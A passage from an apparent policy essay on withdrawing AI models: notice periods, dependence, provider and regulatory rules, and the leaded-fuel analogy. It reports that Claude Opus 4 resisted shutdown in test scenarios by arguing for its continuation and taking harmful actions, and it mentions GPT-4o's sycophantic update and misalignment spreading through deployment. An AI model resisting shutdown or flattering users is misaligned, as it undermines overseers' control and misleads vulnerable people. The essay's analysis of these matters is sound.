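| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop switching models mid-conversation or restricting the model's behavior | 21% |
| Let users choose their model | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
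| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice, help with moving and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve old versions or let people run them independently | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

More than half of the posts that made a demand asked for something other than GPT-4o itself, often an explanation or an answer, which OpenAI could have given without keeping the model. OpenAI's conduct probably made the protest worse. At the launch of GPT-5, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, and an employee later posted "I hope it dies soon" about the model.

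Only 2.3 percent of the classified posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Wu takes this as a sign that users doubted whether replacement was possible at all. A simpler explanation is that people who found a good alternative had less reason to keep posting under a hashtag for saving GPT-4o.

The percentages are rough. Wu checked the coding of reasons by comparing how five AI models and one person coded 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good for the main categories. Wu has not yet checked the coding of demands. Each account posted about ten times on average, so persistent protesters count for more than people who posted once. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027, after which nobody could repeat the coding with the same model.

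The accounts in Wu's study may also not be typical of GPT-4o's users. Even if each belonged to a different daily user, they would make up only about 6 percent of Fortune's figure of 100,000 daily users. The rest may have minded the withdrawal less, or just disliked posting in public.

### Distress is not the same as lasting harm

The posts are good evidence that some people were upset, sometimes severely, but weak evidence of what happened to them later. Neither study followed individuals over time or measured their health, and Wu deliberately drew no conclusions about anyone's psychological state. The number of posts fell gradually after the February removal. People may have recovered, found another model, or given up on changing OpenAI's mind.

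The removal may even have helped some of the people it upset. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependence. Someone who lost a companion in February might have been sleeping better and seeing more friends by summer, or might have been lonelier than before, and the posts are consistent with either outcome. The families suing OpenAI allege harm from using ChatGPT, not from losing a model, so their cases don't settle whether the removal helped.

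OpenAI's decisions made some useful comparisons possible. In August 2025 paying users got GPT-4o back and free users did not, and in 2026 some business customers kept it seven weeks longer than everyone else. With users' consent, researchers could compare the wellbeing of heavy GPT-4o users in these groups before and several months after each removal. They would have to account for differences between people who pay and people who don't, but they would learn much more than they would from collecting more posts.

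### A faulty update withdrawn in days

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and began to undo it within days. This is the clearest case here of a company withdrawing a version for safety. OpenAI gave no notice, but users didn't have to migrate anything because the company returned them to the previous version.

If OpenAI had left the update in place for a year, people would have built habits around its flattery, and removing it might have caused a protest like the one over GPT-4o itself. Delaying a withdrawal can make users dependent on the model, which later seems to justify delaying further.

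### Companions that change or disappear

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, which many users treated as a romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play without warning and described its new filters as a safety measure. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and vulnerable people.

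The app kept working and each companion kept its name, but users felt that someone they knew had changed. Studies that Lai reviews describe users who were "distraught" and users who spoke of the change as a death. Late the following month, Luka let only people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

American regulators had treated leaded petrol in much the same way, keeping it on sale for old cars while requiring new ones to use unleaded. Fewer people then depend on the old product over time, and no one has to give it up. But if the feature itself does harm, the people who keep it are those who have used it longest and may be most attached to it.

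Soulmate, another companion app, shut down altogether. Lai describes a study in which some of its users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service. Whether users had a substitute depended partly on what they believed they had lost. Those who thought of the companion as a personality that could move between services could try to recreate it, while those who saw it as bound to the app were more likely to grieve as if it had died.

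Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, phased out open-ended chat for users under 18. Families had sued the company over harm to teenagers, and regulators were asking questions. On October 29, 2025, the company announced that it would end these chats by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, with further reductions to follow. Users under 18 could still use the characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos.

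Unlike an ordinary notice, a taper reduces exposure during the notice period. If the limit had fallen evenly from two hours a day to nothing over the 27 days, a teenager could have chatted for up to about 27 hours, half of what a constant two-hour limit would have allowed. Heavy users would have had to cut back at once, while someone who chatted for ten minutes a day would hardly have noticed until the end.

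Tapering also has weaknesses. A teenager in distress could run out of time mid-conversation, and one who gave a false age might avoid the limit. To judge whether tapering worked better than a sudden stop, researchers would need to know how many teenagers moved to other companion apps and how they felt some months later.

### The Pentagon removes Claude

The US defence department ordered an end to its use of Claude because of a dispute with Anthropic, the model's supplier, not because tests had found the model dangerous. Anthropic wanted its contract to restrict Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain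 risk and gave the department six months to stop using the company's products.

The military depended heavily on Claude, which it had used in classified work since 2024. Claude helped analysts sort satellite images and drone video and identify possible targets, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting. CBS News reported that the order also covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

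The deadline moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have ended on August 27. A March 6 memo from the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, until September 2. An almost identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29, which gave the department 214 days from the announcement.

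Some contractors had much less time. The Air Force did not issue its own order until May 21, seven weeks after the April memo. On July 9, its research laboratory told contractors in writing to remove Claude by September 1. Some had heard earlier, but the others had 54 days instead of seven months.

Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. Software companies buy services from one another, so a contractor might not know that a program it had bought sent requests to Claude. An aircraft owner, by contrast, can read the required fuel on a label beside the filler cap.

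The March memo allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical activities with no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risks, and Davies alone could approve it. Someone who just found the replacement less useful would not have qualified.

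Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10. He said work on Maven, a military intelligence system made by the software company Palantir, had moved "months ago." Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI agreed within hours of the ban to supply its models for classified networks, and that Maven's users were also trying xAI's Grok. A federal appeals court upheld the ban on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In early October the BBC learned that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

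Accounts of how well the change went differ, and they tend to follow the speakers' interests. Michael, who was defending a policy, said it had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models better. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, who was defending a product, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing them would be painful. Several of the BBC's sources also said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran, so the last part of the work ran past the deadline.

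An unsigned article on Circlo says that a contractor's chief executive had expected recertifying replacements for classified networks to take 12 to 18 months, and that staff had gone back to spreadsheets for some of the analysis. If so, a figure of 90 percent moved might not show that people now do some work more slowly or less well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the limits of the government's platform, such as being unable to build agents, so the comparison reveals little about the replacement models.

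Even with these doubts, the department moved most of its classified work in about six and a half months, although it had relied, in Michael's words, solely on one model. It had advantages that most customers lack, including several large suppliers eager for the contract and the power to order its staff and contractors to comply. A small hospital might still have been choosing a replacement after the same 214 days.

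### Complaints over GPT-5.6

OpenAI now replaces ChatGPT's models so often that complaints about one removal can overlap with the next. It removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT on October 14, 2026, after about four weeks' notice. Jin (2026) had reported the plan in September in *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию*. In late November, OpenAI confirmed that it would remove GPT-5.6 on December 23, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026).

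Users protested on X about losing their favourite model. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports that fans considered GPT-6.2 inferior and that one called the change "painful." GPT-6.2 may be worse for the tasks they care about, but nobody has counted these complaints as Lai and Wu counted the earlier ones. It is also too early to tell how many of these users will miss GPT-5.6 in spring, because it was still available in early December and people complain most loudly when a company can still change its mind.

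### What made a difference

The cases varied in notice, substitutes and dependence all at once.

| Withdrawal | Notice | Substitute | Dependence | Did the decision stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | The previous version | A few days' use | Yes |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | GPT-5 | Work habits and emotional bonds | Reversed for paying users within days |
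| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | The same, among fewer users | Yes |
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | None | None in the app | Emotional bonds | Reversed for existing users the next month |
| Character.AI chat for under-18s, 2025 | 27 days, with a falling limit | Stories and videos | Strong for some, but not measured here | Yes |
| Claude in the defence department, 2026 | 214 days | Models from OpenAI and xAI | Built into classified systems | Yes, despite a court challenge |

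Both decisions that a company reversed had taken effect without notice. They had also affected paying customers who were emotionally attached to the models, so the lack of notice may not have caused the reversals. The April update shows that a lack of notice does little harm by itself if people have hardly used the model and can return to the one they had before.

Notice did not prevent protest either. Wu found more posts around the February removal, which came with 15 days' warning, than around the August removal, which came with none. The February removal was final, and the protesters had organised by then. The 15 days gave them time to campaign but probably not enough time for many to adjust. OpenAI kept to its decision anyway, so the number of posts doesn't seem to have decided the outcome.

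The kind of dependence seems to matter more than its strength. The defence department had built Claude into some of its most sensitive systems, but it could define what the model had to do, test other models on the same work and pay people to make the change. A person who misses GPT-4o's manner has no such test for a replacement, and engineers can't rebuild a relationship by rewriting a prompt. More time helps users like the department finish switching. It may help people who miss GPT-4o get used to the loss, but it won't bring them closer to a substitute.

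OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day in February, with the same notice period, but said that only GPT-4o needed a special explanation. This suggests that people's feelings about GPT-4o were the reason, although the three models also had different numbers of users.

Six cases are far too few to determine how much notice is enough, particularly as they are known because somebody objected. Quiet retirements rarely make the news, so the list makes withdrawal look more contentious than it usually is. In none of these cases did a company publicly declare a long-established model unsafe and then withdraw it from everyone. The April update was only days old, Character.AI restricted one age group, and OpenAI cited low use when it retired GPT-4o. Users might accept a removal more readily if they saw evidence of danger, or they might dispute the evidence.

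Providers could learn more from ordinary retirements, where no one is in danger. OpenAI could give randomly chosen business accounts three, six or nine months' notice of the same shutdown, then compare how many had switched to another model by the deadline and how many had needed help. Unlike Kim's study of public code, this would separate the effect of notice from differences between providers' customers. Independent researchers would have to survey people attached to an AI companion about how they were doing, once before the shutdown and again several months later.

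## Who can order an unsafe AI model out of use, and what exceptions are allowed?

A company that hosts an AI model can switch it off within hours, and there is little to stop it except its own promises and contracts. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to make a provider withdraw a model from the EU market. American federal agencies must stop using certain AI systems that lack required safeguards, unless an official grants a waiver. Nobody has an equivalent power over copies people have already downloaded.

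### How much notice providers promise

OpenAI promises six months' notice only for generally available models. Customers who build on a preview, an early release for testing, may get as little as two weeks. The safety exception overrides all these notice periods. In August 2026 OpenAI still promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but by November it had dropped that sentence. The exception also covers "compliance", which could include much more than danger, and OpenAI does not say whether customers will see its reasons.

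Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. Its last six announcements came 60 to 62 days before retirement, while Claude Opus 3 got 189 days' notice in 2025. The policy has no safety exception, so read literally, it would require Anthropic to keep serving a dangerous model for two more months. The company presumably wouldn't do that, but with a written exception, customers would know what to expect.

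Google Cloud usually sets a model's retirement date when it releases the model, and blocks new users a month before that date. The company can also change the date. According to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, it postponed one image model's retirement by five months when the model was 18 days from retiring.

Google's separate service for developers sometimes replaces a model without interruption. On October 8, 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced more automatic routing on December 1, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. This method could remove a dangerous model at once without causing an outage. But it gives customers a model they may never have tested, and a program that relied on the old model's behavior may start producing errors that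 nobody notices.

Databricks, a data company that resells access to models, uses redirection more cautiously. Under its *AI models maintenance policy*, it redirects requests only when a model's maker gives too little notice, and only to a compatible version at the same price. Developers have until the end of the normal notice period to test and choose a replacement, after which requests fail.

In November 2025 Microsoft promised at least 120 days' notice for most models in its catalogue, but only 60 for generally available OpenAI models. Its policy also set a minimum of 90 days between deprecation and retirement, but on its timetable Microsoft's own Phi-3 models had 61 days and one AI21 Labs model had 28. Microsoft also warns that a model's maker may retire it on shorter notice.

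### Retired by its maker, still on sale elsewhere

A model can remain available on another company's service for months after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on June 15, 2026, but Amazon Web Services' *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists October 14 as its last day on Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for models. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on November 30, but the model will stay on Bedrock until April 8, 2027.

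If resellers still offer a model after its maker retires it, customers can use it there while they finish switching. But if the model is unsafe, the danger remains unless the maker can also order resellers to stop. Amazon has accepted such a condition for at least one model, GPT-6.1 Sol. AWS's *Model lifecycle* applies OpenAI's retirement terms to it, including the safety exception. Every provider that sells through others should have the same clause, because customers who lose a model on one service have an obvious reason to look for it on another.

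### Paying for more time

Amazon lets some late users stay on a retiring model at a higher price. For models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026, it gives at least six months' notice before retirement. After at least three months, the model's maker may raise the price for the rest of the notice period. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer* gives the late price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) and $30 per million output tokens, twice the original price.

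The surcharge puts the most pressure on heavy users. A customer who sends 100 million tokens a month and receives 20 million would pay $1,200 instead of $600, and the extra $600 is probably less than the cost of a programmer's time to switch. A customer with a hundred times the traffic would pay an extra $60,000 a month and would have a strong reason to switch quickly. If harm rises with use, these heavy users should switch first. But the model's maker sets the price and profits from it, so the maker also has a reason to let them keep using the model.

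Bedrock's rules for newer models do not include this late-price period. After a model's last day, a customer needs a private arrangement with its maker to keep using it. OpenAI similarly offers to discuss dedicated capacity, which means computers reserved for one customer.

Neither OpenAI nor Amazon rules out selling private access to a model withdrawn because it is dangerous. Both companies should prohibit this, at least by default. A fee covers the cost of running the model but does not help the people it harms, and selling access would give people reason to doubt that the provider withdrew the model for safety. An exception for researchers studying the fault on a closed system is reasonable.

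Providers can also close an old model to new customers. Amazon does this as soon as the notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model. Databricks keeps a deprecated model available only to customers who used it in the previous 30 days. Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to past users in September 2026, before it had deprecated them. These rules stop dependence from growing while customers prepare to leave. A provider could close a model to new customers as soon as it suspected a serious fault. However, Amazon's 15-day rule could cut off a program that runs only once a month.

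### Keeping the weights

A developer can retire a model and still keep its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number.

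Anthropic gave four reasons for softening the retirement of its models. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Anthropic also worries about how models behave when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence, and when the scenario left it no other option, it took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

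Anthropic interviews models about their development and use, and records any preferences they express about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for those users. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

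Stored weights are useful after a safety withdrawal, regardless of one's view of the interviews. The provider can restore the model if the withdrawal turns out to have been a mistake, or test it against its successor, and a court may want the weights as evidence. The provider also has to guard the weights well, because nobody could control the model if a thief published them.

The test results with Claude Opus 4 are also relevant to notice periods. If a model had resisted retirement in tests and was working as an agent with access to company systems, the provider would be wise to remove that access before announcing a retirement date. The Claude Opus 4 tests used invented situations, so they don't show that a model would resist a real retirement.

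### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the products that companies build with them. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

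The Commission can begin with a formal dialogue. If the provider of a model with the most serious kinds of risk offers adequate safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The act sets no fixed notice period for a withdrawal and doesn't list customers who may keep using the model. Customers' dependence on the model can still affect the outcome, because EU authorities must act proportionately. A hospital could therefore argue for a short delay, but it has no right to one.

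Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to meet the rules. Few models last that long, so the extra time has limited effect. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and plans to end its last developer access in January 2027, almost seven months before the deadline.

### Old systems that the AI Act spares

The exemptions for products are much more generous. The act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU amended the law that summer. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the requirements now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in fields such as employment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have EU safety rules.

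Lawmakers separated the AI amendments from a larger package and hurried them through before the original deadline could take effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cooley, another law firm, gives July 27 as the day the changes took effect, six days before that deadline. Companies that had prepared on time gained little from it. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

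A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline does not have to meet the new requirements until its design changes significantly. The amendments clarify that selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type. A supplier could therefore keep selling an old hiring system to new customers for years. By contrast, American regulators let people keep driving cars that used leaded petrol but didn't let factories keep building them.

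Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole", according to the website Agent Liability EU. The exemption has no end date for private employers and schools, but high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if nobody has changed them.

The exemption can also discourage suppliers from improving an old system, since an improvement might bring it under the full rules. But suppliers whose products use a hosted model may soon have to replace that model anyway, because the typical model version lasts only 16 months before its provider retires it. Lawyers will probably argue over whether replacing the model is a significant change. If it is, most of these exemptions will be short, but otherwise a supplier could replace the most important part of a product and keep its exemption.

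Old systems get no such protection from the act's outright bans. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, describes two bans that began on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to using these systems as well as selling them, so existing customers must stop using them too.

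### American agencies and their waivers

The United States has no general law that lets a regulator withdraw an unsafe AI model from private customers. The Federal Trade Commission has removed some systems under consumer protection law, one company at a time. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built with its users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after the company's system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves. Both settlements concerned how one company had treated its customers, so other companies remained free to use similar software.

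The federal government has a clearer rule for its own use of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to introduce safeguards that include testing before use, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using any system that still lacks these safeguards until it complies. The rule does not apply to national security systems, and agencies can exempt small pilot projects.

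An agency's chief AI officer can waive safeguards for a particular system after finding in writing that they would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The second ground lets an agency use its dependence on a system as a legal reason for an exception. For example, an agency that has replaced its caseworkers with software can truthfully say that stopping the software would halt payments, even though the agency created that problem. The official who grants the waiver also works for the agency that wants to keep the system. The defence department set a stricter test for exemptions from its ban on Claude, because a unit also had to have no viable alternative.

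Agencies report their waivers to the budget office system by system, so counting the waivers granted since the deadline has to start with each agency's records. A low total would be reassuring only if agencies had classified their systems honestly, because software that an agency doesn't label high-impact needs no waiver.

The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to decide in advance who can switch a system off, and to safely stop using one that is causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk. A companion guide recommends checking which other systems depend on the system being retired, how the business will continue without it and whether users need help moving to a replacement. The guide also warns against hastily deleting a model that investigators may need later.

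NIST sets no deadlines and cannot enforce its guidance. The advice to list dependencies is still useful, because making the list takes time that an organisation won't have in an emergency. When defence contractors were ordered to remove Claude, they still had to find out where they were using it.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Even if the maker of an open-weight model fully obeys a withdrawal order, people who already have the file can keep using it. Under the AI Act, a recall aims to get a product back, take it out of service or disable it. A carmaker can write to registered owners, but a model's maker usually doesn't know who downloaded it. Many makers have also given up the legal right to object to people using their models, because they released them under common open licences such as Apache 2.0, which they can't revoke as long as users keep to the terms.

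Waiting does not solve the problem either, because a model file does not run out as a stock of leaded fuel does, and each user can copy it for others.

Regulators can often control a model most effectively through the company that runs it for other people. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has, so most of its users rent access from a host. Hosts already drop open-weight models for business reasons. Databricks stopped serving Mistral 7B in February 2026, and Amazon plans to remove DeepSeek-R1 from Bedrock in March 2027. Regulators could ask hosts to do the same for safety. Such requests would not work for a model small enough to run on a laptop.

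Websites that distribute models can take down the files and block exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the file's hash, so a fine-tuned or compressed version would get past that check. Someone would have to search for such versions by name or test how they behave.

Companies that have built an open-weight model into a product can replace it through an update. Regulators can also act against users directly, as the EU does when it bans a use. A hospital or bank would probably comply because it is inspected and has a reputation to protect, but a criminal running the model at home would not. A recall therefore works best on the organisations that are least likely to misuse the model. Makers and regulators should do most of their checking before release, while they can still keep the weights private.

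### The rules compared

| Rule | Who decides | Ground | Notice | Who is exempt | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | OpenAI | Any; safety or compliance allows a faster retirement | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Some customers with dedicated capacity | By agreement |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Any | 60 days | Customers of resellers with later dates | The reseller's date |
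| Google Cloud's policy | Google | Any | Date usually set at release | Existing users in the last month | Retirement date |
| Microsoft's policy (November 2025) | Microsoft or the model's maker | Any | 120 days, or 60 for OpenAI models; sometimes less | Existing users after deprecation | Retirement date |
| Amazon's policy, older models | Amazon and the model's maker | Any | 6 months | Active users, possibly at a higher price | Last day on Bedrock, unless the maker agrees to more |
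| Amazon's policy, newer models | Amazon and the model's maker | Any | Usually 6 months, sometimes 45 days | Customers with a private arrangement | By agreement |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | Breach of the rules or serious risk | No fixed period | Models from before August 2, 2025 have longer to comply | August 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | EU lawmakers | Date of first sale | Rules begin December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Systems already on the market | Significant design change; August 2, 2030 for public authorities |
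| AI Act, new bans | EU lawmakers | Sexual images without consent or of children | In force since December 2, 2026 | Nobody on grounds of earlier use | Does not apply |
| US federal agencies | Each agency | Missing safeguards | One year, to April 3, 2026 | Systems with a waiver, and small pilots | When the agency revokes the waiver or the pilot ends |
| NIST guidance | Each organisation | Severe harm or unacceptable risk | None set | Anyone, because it is voluntary | Does not apply |

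## How far should dependence delay the retirement of an unsafe AI model?

Dependence justifies delay only if the user can do something useful with the extra time, such as test a substitute, and only while keeping the model running does less harm than cutting that user off. Regulators of leaded aviation fuel have faced the same choice for decades. AI models differ from the fuel in several ways, most of which favour acting sooner.

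### Earlier comparisons of lead and AI

Writers who compare AI with leaded petrol mostly do so to warn about companies that ignore or deny harm. In *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I*, an essay for the newsletter Changing Lanes, Miller (2024) compares three kinds of AI danger to three products of industrial chemistry. Mustard gas represents systems that are useful only as weapons, and dynamite represents tools that work equally well as weapons. Leaded petrol represents tools that do unintended harm because their makers are careless or indifferent. AI companions that draw lonely people further into isolation are one example. Miller recommends listening to critics before such systems become widespread, but this is little help once they already are.

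*Regulation Works*, part of an online series about the software industry, focuses on harm that is spread thinly over many people. No single tank of leaded petrol measurably injured a child, so it was hard to hold anyone responsible, and producers encouraged doubt about the evidence. In *AI and Gasoline*, Weinstein (2026) accuses both industries of putting profit before people, and mentions dependence only as a scheme to hook users who will later have to pay.

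None of these three pieces discusses owners who are stuck with the old product. Two essays that use other analogies come closer. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* points out that nobody can now live entirely without plastic, and that production keeps rising despite regulation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* recounts how, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 90 percent of the staff threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days. The essay treats this as a small preview of an AI system that people cannot remove even after they decide it is too risky. Loyalty to a chief executive is very different from reliance on software, but in both cases a formal power to remove something may have little effect if enough people depend on it.

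### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

| Feature | Leaded avgas | AI model | Does the AI case give more reason to delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end supply | Refiners, airports and regulators, over years | The provider, within hours, if it hosts the model | No |
| Cost of switching | Approval for each aircraft, and sometimes engine work | A few lines of code for most users, months of work for some | Only for a minority |
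| What failure does to the user | The engine may stop in flight | Usually an error message, sometimes a wrong answer that nobody notices | Only in critical services |
| Who bears the hazard | Mostly people on the ground | Users, strangers or both, depending on the fault | Only if informed adults bear it themselves |
| Speed of replacement | The average aircraft is over 45 years old | The median version lasts 16 months | No |
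| Whether the hazard can rise suddenly | Hardly, because the lead in each gallon stays the same | Yes, for example when someone publishes a new jailbreak | No |
| Whether copies survive | Stocks run out | Downloaded copies can last indefinitely | Sometimes |

The biggest difference is that most AI customers who say they cannot switch could do so if someone paid for the work. In 2010, an owner with a high-compression engine could not have bought an approved unleaded 100-octane fuel at any price. *The Model Deprecation Cliff* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, says that switching models can require writing new prompts, recalibrating tests and dealing with stored prompt data that no longer works. Someone other than the customer can pay for all of this, so helping a customer move is often an alternative to giving the customer more time.

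The two cases are more alike in how a withdrawal can hurt people. An aircraft with no fuel stays on the ground, while one with the wrong fuel may crash just after takeoff. A hospital that loses a model can often go back to slower work by hand, but it may injure patients if it rushes an untested replacement into use. In both cases, a hurried substitute is usually more dangerous than having none. The exceptions are services people cannot do without for even a few days, such as medical flights to a remote village or software that has taken over from staff who have since left.

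A hosted model is easier to withdraw than leaded avgas, but its withdrawal is harder on users. Pilots can fill up at another airport or use what is left in the tank, whereas customers cannot store a reserve of a hosted model. A provider could ease the change by switching the model off for an hour on an announced day and again for longer a few weeks later. Customers would then discover forgotten programs that rely on the model while the provider could still turn it back on.

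The danger from an AI model can also change during the notice period. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that developers should assess whether misalignment (goals or behavior the developer did not intend) could spread through a deployment after release. It criticizes OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 and xAI's on Grok 4.1 for leaving this out. Because an AI model could become more dangerous in this way, while 100LL could not, a provider that gives users extra time should reserve the right to cancel it.

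Delay can be justified when copies of unsafe models remain available elsewhere. If a provider abruptly closes a hosted model, some users may move to an open-weight model with no filters or monitoring. Keeping those users on a service with safeguards for a few more weeks could be safer. This argument applies only if they would otherwise switch to something less safe, and it is weak for a business whose obvious next choice is the provider's newer model.

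### Four positions on delay

One position is to wait until every user can switch. People who built an aircraft or a business around a legal product did nothing wrong, and withdrawing it hurts them in identifiable ways, while the harm from continued use is often visible only in statistics. Waiting also avoids rushed substitutes. These arguments were strong for high-compression aircraft before 2022.

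But waiting lets the slowest user set the date for everybody, and few people have a reason to pay for a new product while the old one is still on sale. Kim found that most public software projects stopped using a retired model only after it had shut down, so a provider that waited for those developers to switch first might never shut a model down.

Others would set a firm date and leave the last users to deal with the consequences. Officials would not have to judge whose hardship is real, so users would gain nothing by exaggerating it, and makers of substitutes would know when they will have customers. But the last users may be late because they are poor, not because they are lazy. If a village clinic cannot afford to replace its software, its patients suffer too. A deadline also works only if people believe it will hold. The US defence department moved its deadline for removing Claude twice,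 and every postponement gives users a reason to expect another.

A third group of arguments supports stopping at once when the danger is above some level. If a model can help someone kill thousands of people, a customer's inconvenience is not a good enough reason to keep it running. A provider can also suspend a hosted model and restore it later, so it can act before it is certain of the danger. An immediate stop is therefore less drastic for a hosted model than for a fuel whose only supplier might never reopen its plant.

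The threshold for stopping a model immediately is hard to choose because early evidence of harm is usually limited and a false alarm can cause outages in thousands of programs. The provider should therefore write down in advance how severe and how likely a harm must be to meet that threshold.

The remaining option is to end supply for most users and exempt a few. This gives extra time only to people who can use it. However, someone must judge the claims for exemption, and exempt users have good reason to spend money on lobbying for a renewal instead of on switching. Exemptions also undermine the phase-out if the exempt few account for most of the use. Congress took nearly the opposite approach to leaded avgas when it stopped most airports from restricting sales of the fuel to anyone, mainly because some aircraft had no other fuel.

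These positions suit different levels of danger. An immediate stop makes sense for the most severe hazards, and a firm retirement date is enough for a mild hazard that most users can easily avoid. For hazards in between, exemptions seem best in principle, but their value depends on whether they end.

### What happens when rules spare existing equipment

Economists have studied a similar problem in grandfathering, where rules are stricter for new equipment than for old. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) explains why legislators like such rules. Building pollution controls into a new factory is often cheaper than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules for existing factories seems unfair. Existing factories also have owners who can organise against a rule, while unbuilt factories do not. Established companies may even welcome strict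 rules for newcomers, because these keep out competitors.

But sparing old equipment gives its owners a reason to keep it. In Stavins' model, a company buys a machine if the machine's lifetime earnings, less maintenance, at least cover its price:

∫₀ᵀ [NR − C(t)] e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

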